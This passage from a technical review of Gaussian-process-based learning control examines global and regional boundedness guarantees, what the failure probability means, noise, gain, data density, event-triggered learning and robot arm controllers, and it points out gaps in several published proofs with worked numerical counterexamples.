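If c is below about 3.2, V decreases everywhere outside some ball, so the guarantee is global. Viscous friction is proportional to speed, so the guarantee stays global if the friction coefficient is below about 3.2 per second, even if the GP does not model friction at all. A cubic term grows too fast to satisfy any such limit.

Both kinds of statistical assumption rule out x³ if they hold on the whole line. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) states the norm-based bounds for an arbitrary input set, which need not be bounded. But a function with RKHS norm B never exceeds B times the kernel's scale s, so the assumption already bounds f globally.

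The Bayesian bound needs a bounded set, because its grid would otherwise have infinitely many points. A random draw from the GP has infinitely many nearly independent values along the line, so somewhere it exceeds any fixed multiple of σ. But if we divide space into shells and give each one a share of the failure probability δ, the factor √β grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the distance. The feedback grows faster than this, so it still outweighs the model error at large distances.

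The difficulty is that the prior may not be believable far from the data. An engineer might reasonably trust a smoothness assumption in the machine's normal operating range but have no grounds for trusting it at ten times the usual speed.

### Assuming that the dynamics are bounded

Umlauft and Hirche get a global result by assuming that f and g are differentiable and bounded everywhere. With the squared exponential kernel and a fixed data set, μ is also bounded, so the model error stays below some constant D at every state. If g is known, V = r²/2 falls whenever |r| exceeds D/k_c. The tracking error is therefore globally ultimately bounded for a fixed data set and every positive gain (their Corollary 2). The argument uses no statistics and has no failure probability, but the size of the bound is unknown because D is unknown.

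The second stage determines the size of the ultimate bound. Once the joint's error has entered a bounded set, a bound on the model error within that set is enough, and it is usually much smaller than D. The argument is not circular, because the proof that the joint reaches the set does not use this smaller bound.

The frictionless pendulum shows both stages. Gravity contributes at most 1 to the acceleration, and the model learned from two data points never exceeds 0.89, so D is 1.89. With k_c = 2, λ = 1 and a target of 0.5, the angle error ends up within 0.95 radians, plus an arbitrarily small margin, whatever the starting angle and speed. Repeating the argument from there with the deterministic error bound, as in the previous section, again lowers the limit to 0.21.

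The engineer needs a value for D to compute such numbers. Umlauft and Hirche do not give one, but their later assumption of a known RKHS norm provides one, because it bounds f by B times s.

Corollary 1 extends the result to a model that changes during operation. The proof then needs a single D that works for every version of the model. If there are infinitely many versions, such a D may not exist even when each version is bounded, so the corollary needs an extra assumption.

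A bounded f also helps prevent the state from reaching infinity in finite time, which matters when the engineer collects data with a poor controller or none. If f and the command are both bounded, the acceleration is limited, so the speed can grow only gradually. Umlauft and Hirche attribute the absence of finite-time escape to differentiability, but that is not enough. The function x³ is differentiable, yet with u = 0, a state that starts at 1 and follows ẋ = x³ reaches infinity in half a second.

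### When the effect of the input is unknown too

In Theorem 1 of the same article, g is unknown and the claimed result is global boundedness for every sufficiently large gain. As the previous section showed, inequality (35) in the proof cannot hold for two or more states, because r² is zero on a hyperplane of nonzero errors (a line when there are two states).

With one state that objection disappears, since r is then the error itself, but (35) can still fail. It requires the ratio g/ĝ to stay above some positive number, whereas the article assumes only that g is positive. Consider

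f(x) = 1 and g(x) = 1/(1 + x²)

Both functions are bounded and differentiable, and g is positive everywhere. Before any data arrive, the controller uses f̂ = 0 and, say, ĝ = 1. With a target of zero,

ẋ = 1 − k_c x/(1 + x²)

For k_c = 4, the state diverges from every start above 3.73, because the input loses its effect faster than the controller increases the input. For k_c = 100, the same happens from every start above 100. A finite data set changes f̂ and ĝ only near the data, so it does not help distant starts. The theorem is therefore false as stated, even in the simplest case.

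The guarantee becomes global again if g has a positive lower limit and ĝ stays between two positive limits. For a robot joint, g is one divided by the inertia, so a positive lower limit on g means that the inertia has an upper limit. Under these assumptions, the ratio g/ĝ stays between two positive numbers. The result is then global for a system with one state under every positive gain, and for a system with two states under any gain that meets the condition from the previous section.

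### Machines that the assumption excludes

A robot arm with several joints obeys the equation

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = τ

as Giacomuzzo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Controller based on Gaussian Processes for Robotic Manipulators*, write it. Here q is the list of joint angles, M the inertia matrix, τ the torques and g(q) gravity (not the input factor from before). The term C(q, q̇) q̇ contains the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. The entries of C are themselves proportional to the joint speeds, so these forces grow with the square of speed, and the arm's f is unbounded. Umlauft and Hirche name most Lagrangian systems, the class that includes robot arms, as examples where g is known. An arm whose links affect one another generally violates their assumption on f.

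This problem predates learned models. The classical robust controller that Giacomuzzo and colleagues start from assumes that a known constant Φ bounds the error in the Coriolis, centrifugal and gravity terms at all positions and speeds. If the model has the wrong mass for a link, that error grows with the square of speed, so no such constant exists.

Their own controller replaces Φ with a GP. Its convergence result assumes that the trajectory the robot generates stays in a compact (closed and bounded) set, which is part of what a boundedness proof should establish. The result also does not identify which starting states satisfy this assumption.

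The arm need not run away like the cubic system, even though its f is also unbounded. Coriolis and centrifugal forces do no net work, so they cannot increase the arm's kinetic energy, whereas x³ pushes the state outward harder as the state grows. A proof can use this property of the arm if its Lyapunov function is built from the arm's energy, but not if it uses a function such as r²/2 or eᵀPe and accounts only for the size of the model error.

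Some work is specific to Euler-Lagrange systems. *Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2018) uses a GP to compensate for the unknown dynamics and reports that the tracking error is globally bounded with a specific probability. *Exponentially Stable Projector-based Control of Lagrangian Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Evangelisti, Della Santina and Hirche, 2024) builds the physical structure into the GP. It derives closed-form expressions for the convergence rate and the final radius, and tests them in simulations of a two-link arm and a soft arm.

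### Restricting the starting states

In their 2021 article, Lederer and colleagues drop the global claim and restrict the guarantee to starting states in X₀, the largest level set of V = eᵀPe that fits inside X. The joint's state cannot leave this ellipse as long as V cannot increase on its boundary.

The guarantee cannot cover every start in X, because a joint near the edge of X that is moving outward will leave X before any finite torque can turn it around. The ellipse also excludes other starts because it fits X badly. Suppose X is the square of angles and velocities from −5 to 5, the target is zero, and k_c = 4 and λ = 2. The ellipse touches the square at velocities of ±5 but reaches angles of only ±1.6, and it covers about a quarter of the square's area. It includes starts from rest only within 1.58 radians of the target, although with a perfect model a start from rest as far as 3.8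 radians away would still remain inside the square.

A moving reference further shrinks the set of starting states the guarantee covers. If the reference is 2 sin t, its speed reaches 2, which leaves a margin of 3 for velocity error before the edge of the region. The ellipse must fit inside the region at all times, so the largest allowed angle error with no velocity error drops from 1.58 to 0.95 radians.

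The final region must also fit inside X₀. If η is constant, this requires X to extend at least 0.72η from the target in velocity. The square in this example is large enough only if η is below 6.9. At states without data, the Bayesian bound for a square of this size is about 9.6 (with s = 1 and the fine grid of the 2019 simulation), so the guarantee does not cover a joint without any measurements.

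A larger X solves this problem. Increasing the edge length from 10 to 1,000 raises the bound only from 9.6 to 10.5, while the available space grows a hundredfold. The theorem then covers a large set of starting states before the engineer has taken any measurements. This requires assuming that f behaves like a draw from the same GP at speeds of several hundred radians per second.

Results in this field usually hold only in a region of the state space. Schoellig and colleagues define their stability properties as local unless they state otherwise. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), on error bounds for predictive control, still assumes a compact set of states and inputs.

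### What the failure probability measures

Even for the starting states it covers, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. As Umlauft and Hirche emphasize, neither the plant nor the controller is random in the system studied so far. The only uncertainty is about which plant the controller is facing, so δ = 0.01 does not mean that a joint exceeds its limit one percent of the time. If the error bound fails, the model is wrong in the same place every time until someone changes it. A joint whose offset at some target exceeds the limit will exceed it again on every return to that target.

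A simulation can make a controller look far better than it is if it draws a fresh model error at each time step. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) criticizes this common practice because a GP describes whole functions, whose values at successive states are strongly correlated. Suppose a joint with k_c = 2 holds a fixed angle, and the model error there has standard deviation σ. If the error stays fixed, r has a standard deviation of 0.5σ. If the simulation redraws the error every 10 milliseconds, positive and negative values largely cancel and the standard deviation is 0.05σ, ten times too small. Shorter time steps reduce it further.

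The two readings of δ from the section on error bounds have different implications for what new data can fix. In the norm-based reading, a failure comes from unlucky noise, and a second data set gives the same joint a new chance of success of at least 99 percent. In the Bayesian reading, the failure may come from the joint itself. If its friction has a narrow peak between two measured angles, measuring again at the same angles will miss the peak again.

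The readings also differ in what 99 percent means once the data are collected. With a fixed function, nothing random is left, so 99 percent describes how often the method succeeds. In the Bayesian case, it is a degree of belief about this particular plant. That belief can include the kernel settings, which *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) treats as random draws from a prior and narrows down using the data. The paper finds no equally evident way to do this for a fixed function.

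It matters to a manufacturer whether its systems learn from separate data or shared data. Suppose δ is 0.01 and 1,000 identical joints each learn from their own measurements. On average, at most 10 of them have an invalid error bound. If all the joints instead use one model learned from a single data set, each has the same chance of an invalid bound, but the bound is either valid for all 1,000 or invalid for all of them.

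If the model changes during operation, the error bound must hold for every version of it. Umlauft and Hirche use a bound that covers all data sets in the sequence with a single failure probability δ. Without such a bound, an engineer who plans 1,000 updates can allot δ/1000 to each. In the Bayesian example, this raises √β from 9.6 to only 10.3.

The tracking bound can still hold when the model error exceeds η, because the excess may be small or occur only at states the joint never visits. In the global setting, a model error 10 percent above η raises the limit on r by 10 percent. In the regional setting, a small excess on the boundary of X₀ can have a larger effect, because it might let the joint leave X₀ and reach states the theorem does not cover.

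A guarantee can also have no δ. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) derives bounds that hold with certainty if the total energy of the noise stays below a known value. Sub-Gaussian noise meets this condition only with a chosen probability, so for that kind of noise the bounds still need δ.

### Random forces that never stop

Wind gusts and vibration are different from a wrong model, because they bring new randomness at every moment. Consider a digital controller that halves its error at each step while a random push d_k arrives:

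x_{k+1} = 0.5 x_k + d_k

Any level above 2 is an ultimate bound if the pushes never exceed 1, but no ultimate bound exists if they are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) give a short proof of the general fact in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*. For any level B, a push larger than 2B takes the state from inside B to outside it, and has some probability ε > 0 at each step. The chance of staying inside for K steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)^K, which tends to zero as K grows.

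The system in this example runs at 100 steps per second and starts from its long-run distribution. Its chance of never exceeding a given level is roughly as follows.

| Level | One minute | One hour | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 93% | practically 0 |
| 8 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99% |

How long the system runs matters here, although it does not matter for a fixed wrong model. A level of 8 is good enough for a machine that will run for a year, but the state will exceed that level if the machine runs for enough years.

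Theorists have therefore defined weaker properties. *Boundedness in probability* limits the state over a finite number of steps, as in the table. *Recurrence* means that the state keeps returning to some bounded set, however far it moves away in between. Culbertson and colleagues define a probabilistic version of input-to-state stability, in which the usual inequality holds over any finite horizon with probability as close to one as desired. Their version measures the noise by an average size instead of its maximum. In simulations of a seven-link robot walking on random steps, it gave useful guarantees for a larger range of step heights than the worst-case version did.

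*Mean-square boundedness* requires only that the average of the squared error remain finite in the long run. Schoellig and colleagues give a Lyapunov theorem for it:

E[V(x_{k+1}) | x_k] − V(x_k) ≤ −ℓ(x_k) + c

where E means the expected value, ℓ is a cost that is positive away from the target, and c is a constant. V may rise at any single step and has to fall only on average when the cost exceeds c. The long-run average cost is then at most c. In the example with V = x², the left side equals −0.75x² + 1, so the average of x² is at most 1.33, and here the limit is exact. A small average still permits rare large excursions, which may be what hurts the person standing next to the robot.

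Designers of predictive controllers often truncate the Gaussian instead. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reports that they assume the model error lies in a compact set containing most of the Gaussian's probability, and calls this a heuristic. A uniform error bound can justify such a set when the error is one fixed function, but not when it is fresh noise. If the set contains 99 percent of the probability and noise arrives 100 times per second, the noise falls outside the set about once per second.

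On a real machine, the model is learned from finite data and disturbances never stop. *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) treats both problems together for linear systems x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t with unknown A and B. The controller estimates both matrices while it runs. The state may become arbitrarily large before the estimates are good, so the proof cannot assume that the state stays in a fixed region during learning. The result holds for every starting state, but because the input is limited, it requires ‖A‖ ≤ 1 so that the system does not amplify its own state.

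The paper's bound on the estimation error holds simultaneously at all times after an initial period, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its bound on the state holds at each later time separately, with probability at least 1 − 3δ. A remark in the paper describes this as the state remaining within the bound, a stronger claim that is impossible under Gaussian noise by the argument of Culbertson and colleagues. With 3δ = 0.01, the theorem allows the state to be outside its bound for an average of 36 seconds per hour.

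## How gain, data and online learning shrink the bound

The filtered error r ends up within about η/k_c of zero, so raising the control gain k_c or lowering the model error bound η shrinks this range. Lowering η takes more data, which an engineer can collect in advance, between runs or while the machine is moving.

### Raising the gain

Raising the gain is the simplest option because it requires no learning. With the controller that keeps the term −λe₂, a gain ten times higher makes the bounds on the angle and velocity errors ten times smaller. In the pendulum example, raising k_c from 2 to 20 reduces the offset at the target −2 from 0.40 to 0.04 radians with the same poor model. Umlauft and Hirche point out that the factor β in front of σ(x) enters the bound only through the ratio β/k_c, so a higher gain can also make up for a conservative β.

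The drawbacks are visible once the control law is written out:

u = −μ(x) + ẍ_d − k_c λ e₁ − (k_c + λ) e₂

The controller multiplies the measured errors, including sensor noise, by these gains. It also responds to a large error with a large command. The table uses λ = 2, a velocity sensor with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 radians per second, and a joint that starts at rest 1 radian from its target. For comparison, gravity accelerates the joint in the pendulum example by at most 1.

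| | k_c = 4 | k_c = 40 | k_c = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on ‖e‖ from V = r²/2 | 0.52η | 0.052η | 0.0052η |
| Limit on ‖e‖ from Theorem 16 (2021) | 0.72η | 0.20η | 0.064η |
| Noise in the command | 0.3 | 2.1 | 20 |
| Feedback command at the start | 8 | 80 | 800 |

At k_c = 40, the noise in the command is already twice the gravity that the learned model is supposed to cancel. A real motor may also be unable to supply the starting command.

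The theorems assume that the controller measures the state exactly, so they do not account for measurement noise. If the angle sensor reads 0.01 radians too high, the joint settles 0.01 radians too low at any gain, in addition to the offset from the model error.

The bound from Theorem 16 falls only as 1/√k_c, where k_c is the gain. With the standard method for choosing P, the ellipse stretches further in the direction of velocity error as k_c grows. The actual velocity error falls almost in proportion to 1/k_c, so the engineer should choose a new P for each gain.

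Gain is less effective if the input factor g is unknown. In their 2020 paper on training data, Lederer and colleagues replace k_c by a smaller effective gain, which for two states is k_c − α(k_c + λ), where α limits the relative error of the learned g. Their proof bounds |k_c r + λe₂| by (k_c + λ)|r|, which fails when r is zero and e₂ is not. The repair from the section on the proof changes the effective gain to k_c − α(k_c + 2λ), and the limit on |r| becomes

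(η_f + α |ẍ_d − μ_f(x)|) / (k_c − α(k_c + 2λ))

where η_f bounds the error of the learned f. With k_c = 40, λ = 1 and α = 0.25, the effective gain is 29.5 instead of the published 29.75, so the slip hardly matters here. The paper then turns the limit on r into a limit on e in the same invalid way as the 2019 theorem. The repaired limit on √(λ²e₁² + e₂²) is √5 times as large as the published one.

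### How measurements reduce the uncertainty

More data lower η by lowering the posterior standard deviation σ(x). The 2021 article by Lederer and colleagues bounds σ(x) using only the measurements near x. Adding a measurement never increases a GP's variance, so the bound can ignore all the others. If m measurements lie within a distance h of x, then for the squared exponential kernel with s = 1

σ²(x) ≤ 1 − exp(−h²/ℓ²) / (1 + σ_n²/m) ≤ h²/ℓ² + σ_n²/m

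The first term on the right comes from the distance to the data and the second from noise, which averages out as m grows.

The middle expression equals the variance that would result if all m measurements came from a single state at distance h from x. The bound therefore does not account for the benefit of having data on several sides of x. In the pendulum example, the two measurements lie 0.5 radians on either side of the angle 0.5. The bound on the standard deviation there is 0.47, while the actual value is 0.19.

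Now spread N measurements evenly over a region with d state dimensions. About N hᵈ of them, up to a constant, lie within a distance h of any given state. A small h reduces the distance term but leaves few measurements to average, so the best h balances the two. The article does this for all Lipschitz continuous kernels, for which the distance term can shrink as slowly as h instead of h². The balance is then at h = N^(−1/(d+1)), and σ falls as N^(−1/(2d+2)). Since √β grows with √(log N), the tracking error falls at least as fast as

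√(log N) · N^(−1/(2d+2))

For the squared exponential kernel, the h² term in the formula above gives a better rate for σ, N^(−1/(d+2)). The table ignores the logarithm.

| States | Data needed to halve the error, general rate | Squared exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 4 | 1,024 times | 64 times |
| 14 (seven joints) | 1.1 billion times | 65,536 times |

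The logarithm in the general rate can matter. For a system with two states and 10,000 existing measurements, halving the rate takes about 260 times as much data, compared with 64 times if the logarithm is ignored.

These are worst-case rates, and smooth functions are easier to learn. With the squared exponential kernel, the information gain grows slowly, so the average variance at the measured states falls roughly as (log N)^(d+1)/N. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving σ therefore takes four times the data for any number of states. But with 14 states, that factor is (log N)¹⁵, which is too large for the rate to be useful with any realistic data set.

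The 2021 article tests the rate in its two-state simulation, with training data on even grids of 4 to 10,000 points. Over this range, the general rate with its logarithm predicts that the bound shrinks by only about 30 percent. The simulated bound fell faster, which the authors attribute to the loose variance bound. In a second test, 25 grid points covered only half of the state space, and the ultimate bound was large where data were missing. The simulated tracking error was also largest there, so the bound, though too wide, indicates where the controller performs badly.

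According to the article, σ(x) also tends to zero if the measurements accumulate along a line through x, so the data do not have to fill the whole state space. A reference trajectory is a curve in the state space, so the rates for one dimension apply to measurements taken along it, however many joints the robot has. The robot's state will be slightly off the curve, but this matters less as the tracking error shrinks.

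### Finding where data are missing

Even along the reference, some places need more data than others. The *ρ-gap*, which Lederer and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the actual distance to nearby data with the largest distance the Lyapunov proof allows. The actual distance is the *M-fill distance*, the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains M training samples. The allowed distance is found by choosing how much the uncertainty may add to V̇ and solving the variance bound for h. The ρ-gap is the square of the actual distance minus the square of the allowed one, and a large positive value marks a place where the data are too sparse.

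For the pendulum joint with k_c = 2 and an error bound of 2.2σ, σ must be below 0.45 for V to fall at |r| = 0.5, and one measurement within 0.47 radians is enough. For V to fall at |r| = 0.1, σ must be below 0.091. A single measurement can't achieve this, because its noise alone leaves a standard deviation of almost 0.1, but ten measurements within 0.085 radians can. The required data density rises steeply as the joint gets closer to its reference.

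The ρ-gap is loose because the variance bound is loose. At the angle 0.5 and |r| = 0.5, the ρ-gap is slightly positive because the nearest measurement is 0.5 radians away, but the actual σ there is 0.19, less than half the permitted value.

If f and g are both unknown, the commands during data collection matter as well as the states, because each measurement gives only the sum f(x) + g(x)u. This sum mostly reflects f when the command u is small and mostly reflects g when it is large. The paper therefore defines separate gaps for the two functions and counts only samples with suitable commands.

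In the paper's simulation, a high-gain controller followed the reference 2 sin t and collected 1,000 samples along it, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Only the 10 percent of samples with the smallest commands counted as data for f, and only the 10 percent with the largest counted as data for g. The learning-based controller then ran with k_c = 40 and λ = 1. The ultimate bound was largest where the samples had large commands, which left f uncertain, and had a smaller peak where large commands were missing. The tracking error peaked and dipped at almost the same times as the bound. Even 1,000 samples on the reference can therefore leave gaps if the commands are unsuitable. The paper suggests using the ρ-gap to choose new measurements, but the simulation does not test whether this beats simpler choices.

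### Adding data during operation

A controller can also decide for itself when to measure. A fixed schedule, such as one measurement every half second, collects too little data in new territory and too much in familiar territory. Umlauft and Hirche instead add a data point at the current state as soon as

βσ(x) ≥ k_c |r|

This *event trigger* comes directly from the Lyapunov proof. If g is known, V = r²/2 is certain to fall as long as the trigger condition does not hold. If the measurement has no noise, the new model is exact at the current state and σ(x) drops to zero there. V then falls again until the joint has moved far enough for the next event. The model becomes more precise as the error shrinks, and the tracking error converges to zero, which no fixed model can guarantee. Because r tends to zero, the usual mistake in converting r to e does no harm here.

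Two details of the proof need repair. First, the formula for β contains the information gain, which is infinite for measurements without noise. The information gain is not needed in this case, because the model error is certain to be at most Bσ(x) if the RKHS norm of f is at most B. Second, the proof shows only that V̇ < 0, which is not enough for convergence, as the section on Lyapunov's theorem explained. Choosing β larger than B guarantees a decay rate. With β = 2B, for instance, the model error never exceeds half of k_c|r|, so r decays at least as fast as exp(−k_c t/2).

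With noisy measurements, one data point reduces σ(x) only to slightly below the noise level σ_n. V is then certain to fall only while |r| exceeds βσ_n/k_c, so the guaranteed error is proportional to the noise. Umlauft and Hirche turn the trigger off once the tracking error is inside a ball of about this size. Turning it off when |r| is small would be safer, because a joint can be far from its reference with r = 0, and the published rule would then trigger new measurements continuously. Repeated measurements can shrink the bound further. A hundred at the same state reduce σ there to about σ_n/10, while β grows only slowly if the engineer computes it from the actual data.

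### The time between events

An event trigger is useless if it fires infinitely often in a finite time (*Zeno behaviour*). Umlauft and Hirche claim a fixed minimum time between events, which would rule this out. They track the ratio σ/|r|, which starts at zero after each noiseless measurement and must reach k_c/β before the next event. They assume that the rate of change of σ is at most a constant L_σ times that of r.

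That assumption fails for a moving reference. Even if r stays constant, the joint moves away from its last data point at the speed of the reference, so σ grows. (The published formula for the minimum time also contains the square root of 4βL_σk_c − (L_σβ + k_c)², which equals −(L_σβ − k_c)², so the root is always zero or imaginary.) Without noise, Zeno behaviour is still impossible if r is not zero at the start. The trigger keeps the model error below k_c|r|, so r cannot shrink faster than exp(−2k_c t), and the time between events has a positive minimum over any finite period. But this minimum can approach zero as the tracking improves.

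Umlauft and Hirche compare the trigger with a fixed schedule in simulation. The plant is a modified pendulum that follows sin t for 100 seconds, with k_c = 1, λ = 1, β = 7 and almost noiseless measurements.

| | Event trigger | Every 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data points | 51 | 200 |
| Computing time | about 5 s | about 11 s |
| Memory | 0.21 MB | 0.48 MB |
| Lyapunov condition βσ ≤ k_c\|r\| | Held throughout | Often violated |

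The error fell roughly exponentially, then reached a numerical limit. The authors set a lower limit of 10⁻⁵ on r, which is also why the events could stop after 51 points. They chose β = 7 by hand instead of computing it from their theorem, so the simulation supports the trigger but does not test the probability guarantee.

In another simulation, g was unknown too, and the controller took a measurement every half second. The reference dropped smoothly from 1 to 0 after 10 seconds. The joint reached both targets with high precision, each time after a few measurements in the new region, but the controller kept adding points there after they were no longer needed.

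### Keeping a single data point

Without noise, the controller can delete all but the newest data point at each event. Umlauft and Hirche prove that the error still converges to zero, because the model only needs to be accurate at the joint's current state. The model is then essentially the last measured value of f, held until the next event.

However, events become more frequent as |r| shrinks. With the settings of the simulation above, the joint moves through its state space at a speed of about 1, and σ grows at the same rate after each measurement, so the next event comes after about |r|/7 seconds. That is 70 events per second at |r| = 0.1 and 700,000 at |r| = 10⁻⁵. The guarantee of convergence to zero therefore requires arbitrarily fast sensors and computers.

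A less extreme rule sets a limit of, say, 50 points and deletes old points only if βσ(x) stays below k_c|r| at the current state. For a periodic reference, it helps to keep points that the joint will pass again. Finding the best subset is a hard combinatorial problem, and Umlauft and Hirche leave it to existing approximate algorithms.

### When computing takes too long

The proofs assume that a new data point improves the model instantly, but the joint keeps moving while the computer refits the GP. This happens even if the computer only updates the old solution, which takes about N² operations instead of the N³ needed to solve from scratch.

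If each update takes T seconds and the next one starts immediately, the newest data point in the model is between T and 2T seconds old. When the joint moves at speed v through a region it has not visited, that point is up to 2vT away, and σ can be as large as 2vTs/ℓ even without noise. The guaranteed bound on |r| is at least β/k_c times this value. With the simulation's settings, this minimum is 14T, or 0.014 for an update time of one millisecond. If an update takes one millisecond with 100 data points and the time grows quadratically with the number of points, it takes 100 milliseconds with 1,000 points, and the minimum rises to 1.4. Storing more old data can therefore worsen the guarantee in new regions, though it helps where the joint has been before.

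Delay is more dangerous if the feedback term also has to wait for the GP's prediction. With a perfect model and λ = 1, the error equation becomes unstable if the feedback arrives more than about 280 milliseconds late for k_c = 4, or 38 milliseconds late for k_c = 40. Raising the gain and enlarging the data set together can therefore destabilize a joint that either change alone would have improved. Computing the feedback in a separate, faster loop avoids this instability.

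A *sliding window* keeps the computing time constant by storing only the most recent measurements. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (Harry, Guay and colleagues, 2025) uses one for *output regulation*, where a controller must follow a reference or reject a disturbance that an unknown external system generates. The controller measures only the output error, not the whole state. It combines high-gain feedback with a filter driven by past commands, and a GP learns the map from the filter's state to the command that keeps the error at zero. The GP updates every T seconds from the latest pairs of filter states and commands.

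Harry and colleagues conclude that the error enters a ball whose radius depends on the GP's error bound multiplied by exp(T), so the guarantee worsens if updates are rare. Their claim that each update lowers the Lyapunov function or leaves it unchanged is weaker than it looks, because the proof replaces the actual squared model error with its expected value, the GP's variance. The proof also assumes that an update only adds a point, but when the window is full, an update also deletes one, which can raise the variance. If the reference's period is longer than the time the window covers, the controller keeps deleting data that it will soon need again.

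### Learning between runs

The computing time hardly matters if the model is updated between runs. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, propose running the machine, refitting the model offline and repeating until the guaranteed tracking error is below a value chosen in advance. Unlike the event trigger, their method can reach any accuracy even with noisy measurements, because each run makes the data along the reference denser.

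For this to work, the engineer must be able to compute the tracking bound before a run, without knowing where the joint will go. Lederer and colleagues solve this by evaluating the error bound on the reference and adding a term for the distance from it:

η(x) ≤ η(x_ref) + L_σ √β ‖e‖

where L_σ limits how fast σ changes with the state. This produces a simple differential equation for a number υ(t) that always exceeds the tracking error:

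υ̇ = −(a − ζL_σ√β) υ + ζη(x_ref(t))

The constant a is the slowest decay rate of the error under a perfect model, and ζ ≥ 1 is a constant for the joint. The bound stays finite only if a exceeds ζL_σ√β, since otherwise uncertainty grows with distance from the reference faster than the feedback can correct it.

For the two-state example with √β = 9.6 and s = ℓ = 1, the condition requires every part of the error to decay at a rate above 9.6 per second. The gains k_c = 80 and λ = 20 are enough, but they multiply the angle error by 1,600, compared with 2 for the gains in the first pendulum example. As data accumulate, √β grows slowly, and the main convergence theorem requires the gains to grow with it. The error therefore vanishes because of both better data and somewhat higher gains.

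The paper's density measure shows how much data this takes. For a kernel with s = 1, a density of D at a state means that at least Dσ_n² measurements are close enough to that state for the squared kernel value to be at least 1 − 1/D. This guarantees σ ≤ √(2/D). For example, the reference sin t traces a circle of length 6.3 in the state space. With a noise level of σ_n = 0.1 and a length scale of 1, about 31 measurements evenly spaced around the circle give D = 100, and hence σ ≤ 0.14 everywhere on it. Reducing this limit to 0.014 requires D = 10,000, which means 100 measurements within 0.01 of every point of the circle, or about 31,000 in total.

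## The argument on robot arms, quadrotors and vehicles

The proof for a single joint relies on the joint having a constant, known inertia and its own motor, and on its error being an ordinary pair of numbers. Most machines lack these features. In a robot arm, the inertia each motor has to move depends on the posture of the whole arm. A quadrotor has only four rotors to control six directions of motion, and a vehicle's orientation is not a vector. Each difference requires a different Lyapunov function, and in several cases the published bound is wrong or too wide to be useful. Most of the tests described here are simulations.

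### Robot arms: a Lyapunov function built from energy

*Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems*, by Thomas Beckers, Dana Kulić and Sandra Hirche, adds a term f_u to the arm equation from the section on starting states:

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = τ + f_u

where f_u stands for friction, payloads and other effects that the engineer has not modelled. The engineer supplies estimates M̂, Ĉ and ĝ, which may be poor, and a GP learns the torque τ̃ that they leave unexplained. With e = q − q_d for the error in the joint angles, the controller is

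τ = M̂ q̈_d + Ĉ q̇_d + ĝ + μ − K_d ė − K_p e

Substituting this into the equation of motion gives

M̂ ë + (Ĉ + K_d) ė + K_p e = μ − τ̃

The true inertia matrix does not appear in the error equation. The tracking error moves like an arm with the estimated inertia M̂, attached to the reference by springs of stiffness K_p and dampers K_d, while the model error acts on it as an outside torque. The only inertia matrix the proof needs to bound is therefore M̂, which the engineer chose.

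The Lyapunov function is the energy of this fictitious arm plus a cross term with a small weight α:

V = ½ ėᵀM̂ė + (energy stored in the springs) + α eᵀM̂ė

Coriolis forces do no work, so they cancel from the derivative of the energy, although they would not cancel from the derivative of r²/2. The cross term is necessary because damping alone does not reduce V when the arm is at rest away from its reference. But the cross term brings back a small Coriolis term that grows with the cube of the error, so α has to be smaller when the arm starts farther from its reference.

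The radius in the theorem is proportional to the largest model error Δ̄. The paper calls the dependence quadratic, but its formula takes the square root of Δ̄². For small α the radius also grows as 1/√α, so starting 100 times further away makes it about ten times larger. Reapplying the theorem from the smaller error, as many times as needed, removes this dependence on the start.

The argument that the result is global has a gap. Δ̄ is the largest model error on a set that must contain the whole trajectory. The proof uses Δ̄ to show that the trajectory is bounded, and only then picks a set large enough to contain it. But a larger set can have a larger Δ̄, for example if the model has the wrong mass for a link.

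### Gains that rise with uncertainty

Beckers and colleagues let both gains increase with the GP's variance, so the arm is stiff only where the model is poor. The variable part of K_p for each joint depends only on that joint's angle, so the springs have a well-defined stored energy. A moving reference changes the stiffness, which also changes this energy, and the proof omits the resulting term. That term is at most the reference speed times the range of K_p times ‖e‖. The error therefore remains bounded, but the radius is larger than stated and is no longer zero when the model is perfect.

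All the tests are simulations. In 30 randomly generated one-joint systems, the GP controller's gains were about a tenth as high as those of a computed-torque controller without a GP, and its maximum error was always smaller. The main case study is an arm with two one-metre links, whose estimated masses and lengths are each 10 percent off. The GP learned from 576 measurements.

| | No GP | GP, constant gains | GP, variable gains |
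|---|---|---|---|
| Position gain | 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 to 9.4 |
| Velocity gain | 10 | 6.1 | 6.1 to 9.4 |
| Largest angle error (rad) | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.082 |
| Largest velocity error (rad/s) | 0.238 | 0.123 | 0.100 |

Most of the improvement comes from the learned model, and the variable gains reduce the largest angle error by another 23 percent.

The paper does not compare its radius with these errors. For constant gains of 7 and 6, the formula gives a radius of at least 110Δ̄ for any α, whereas a constant torque error of size Δ̄ leaves an angle error of only about Δ̄/7. When this arm is stretched out, the eigenvalues of M̂ are 2.8 and 0.022, and the paper's condition for V to be positive requires α to be below their ratio, 0.008. This is much stricter than necessary, since completing the square shows that V stays positive for α up to about 1.6.

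Δ̄ is also very large, because the paper uses the 2009 error bound by Srinivas and colleagues. For 576 measurements, 99 percent confidence, s = 1 and a noise level of 0.1, that bound is more than 1,000 posterior standard deviations. The bound also assumes exact GP inputs, but the simulation adds noise to the measured angles, velocities and accelerations.

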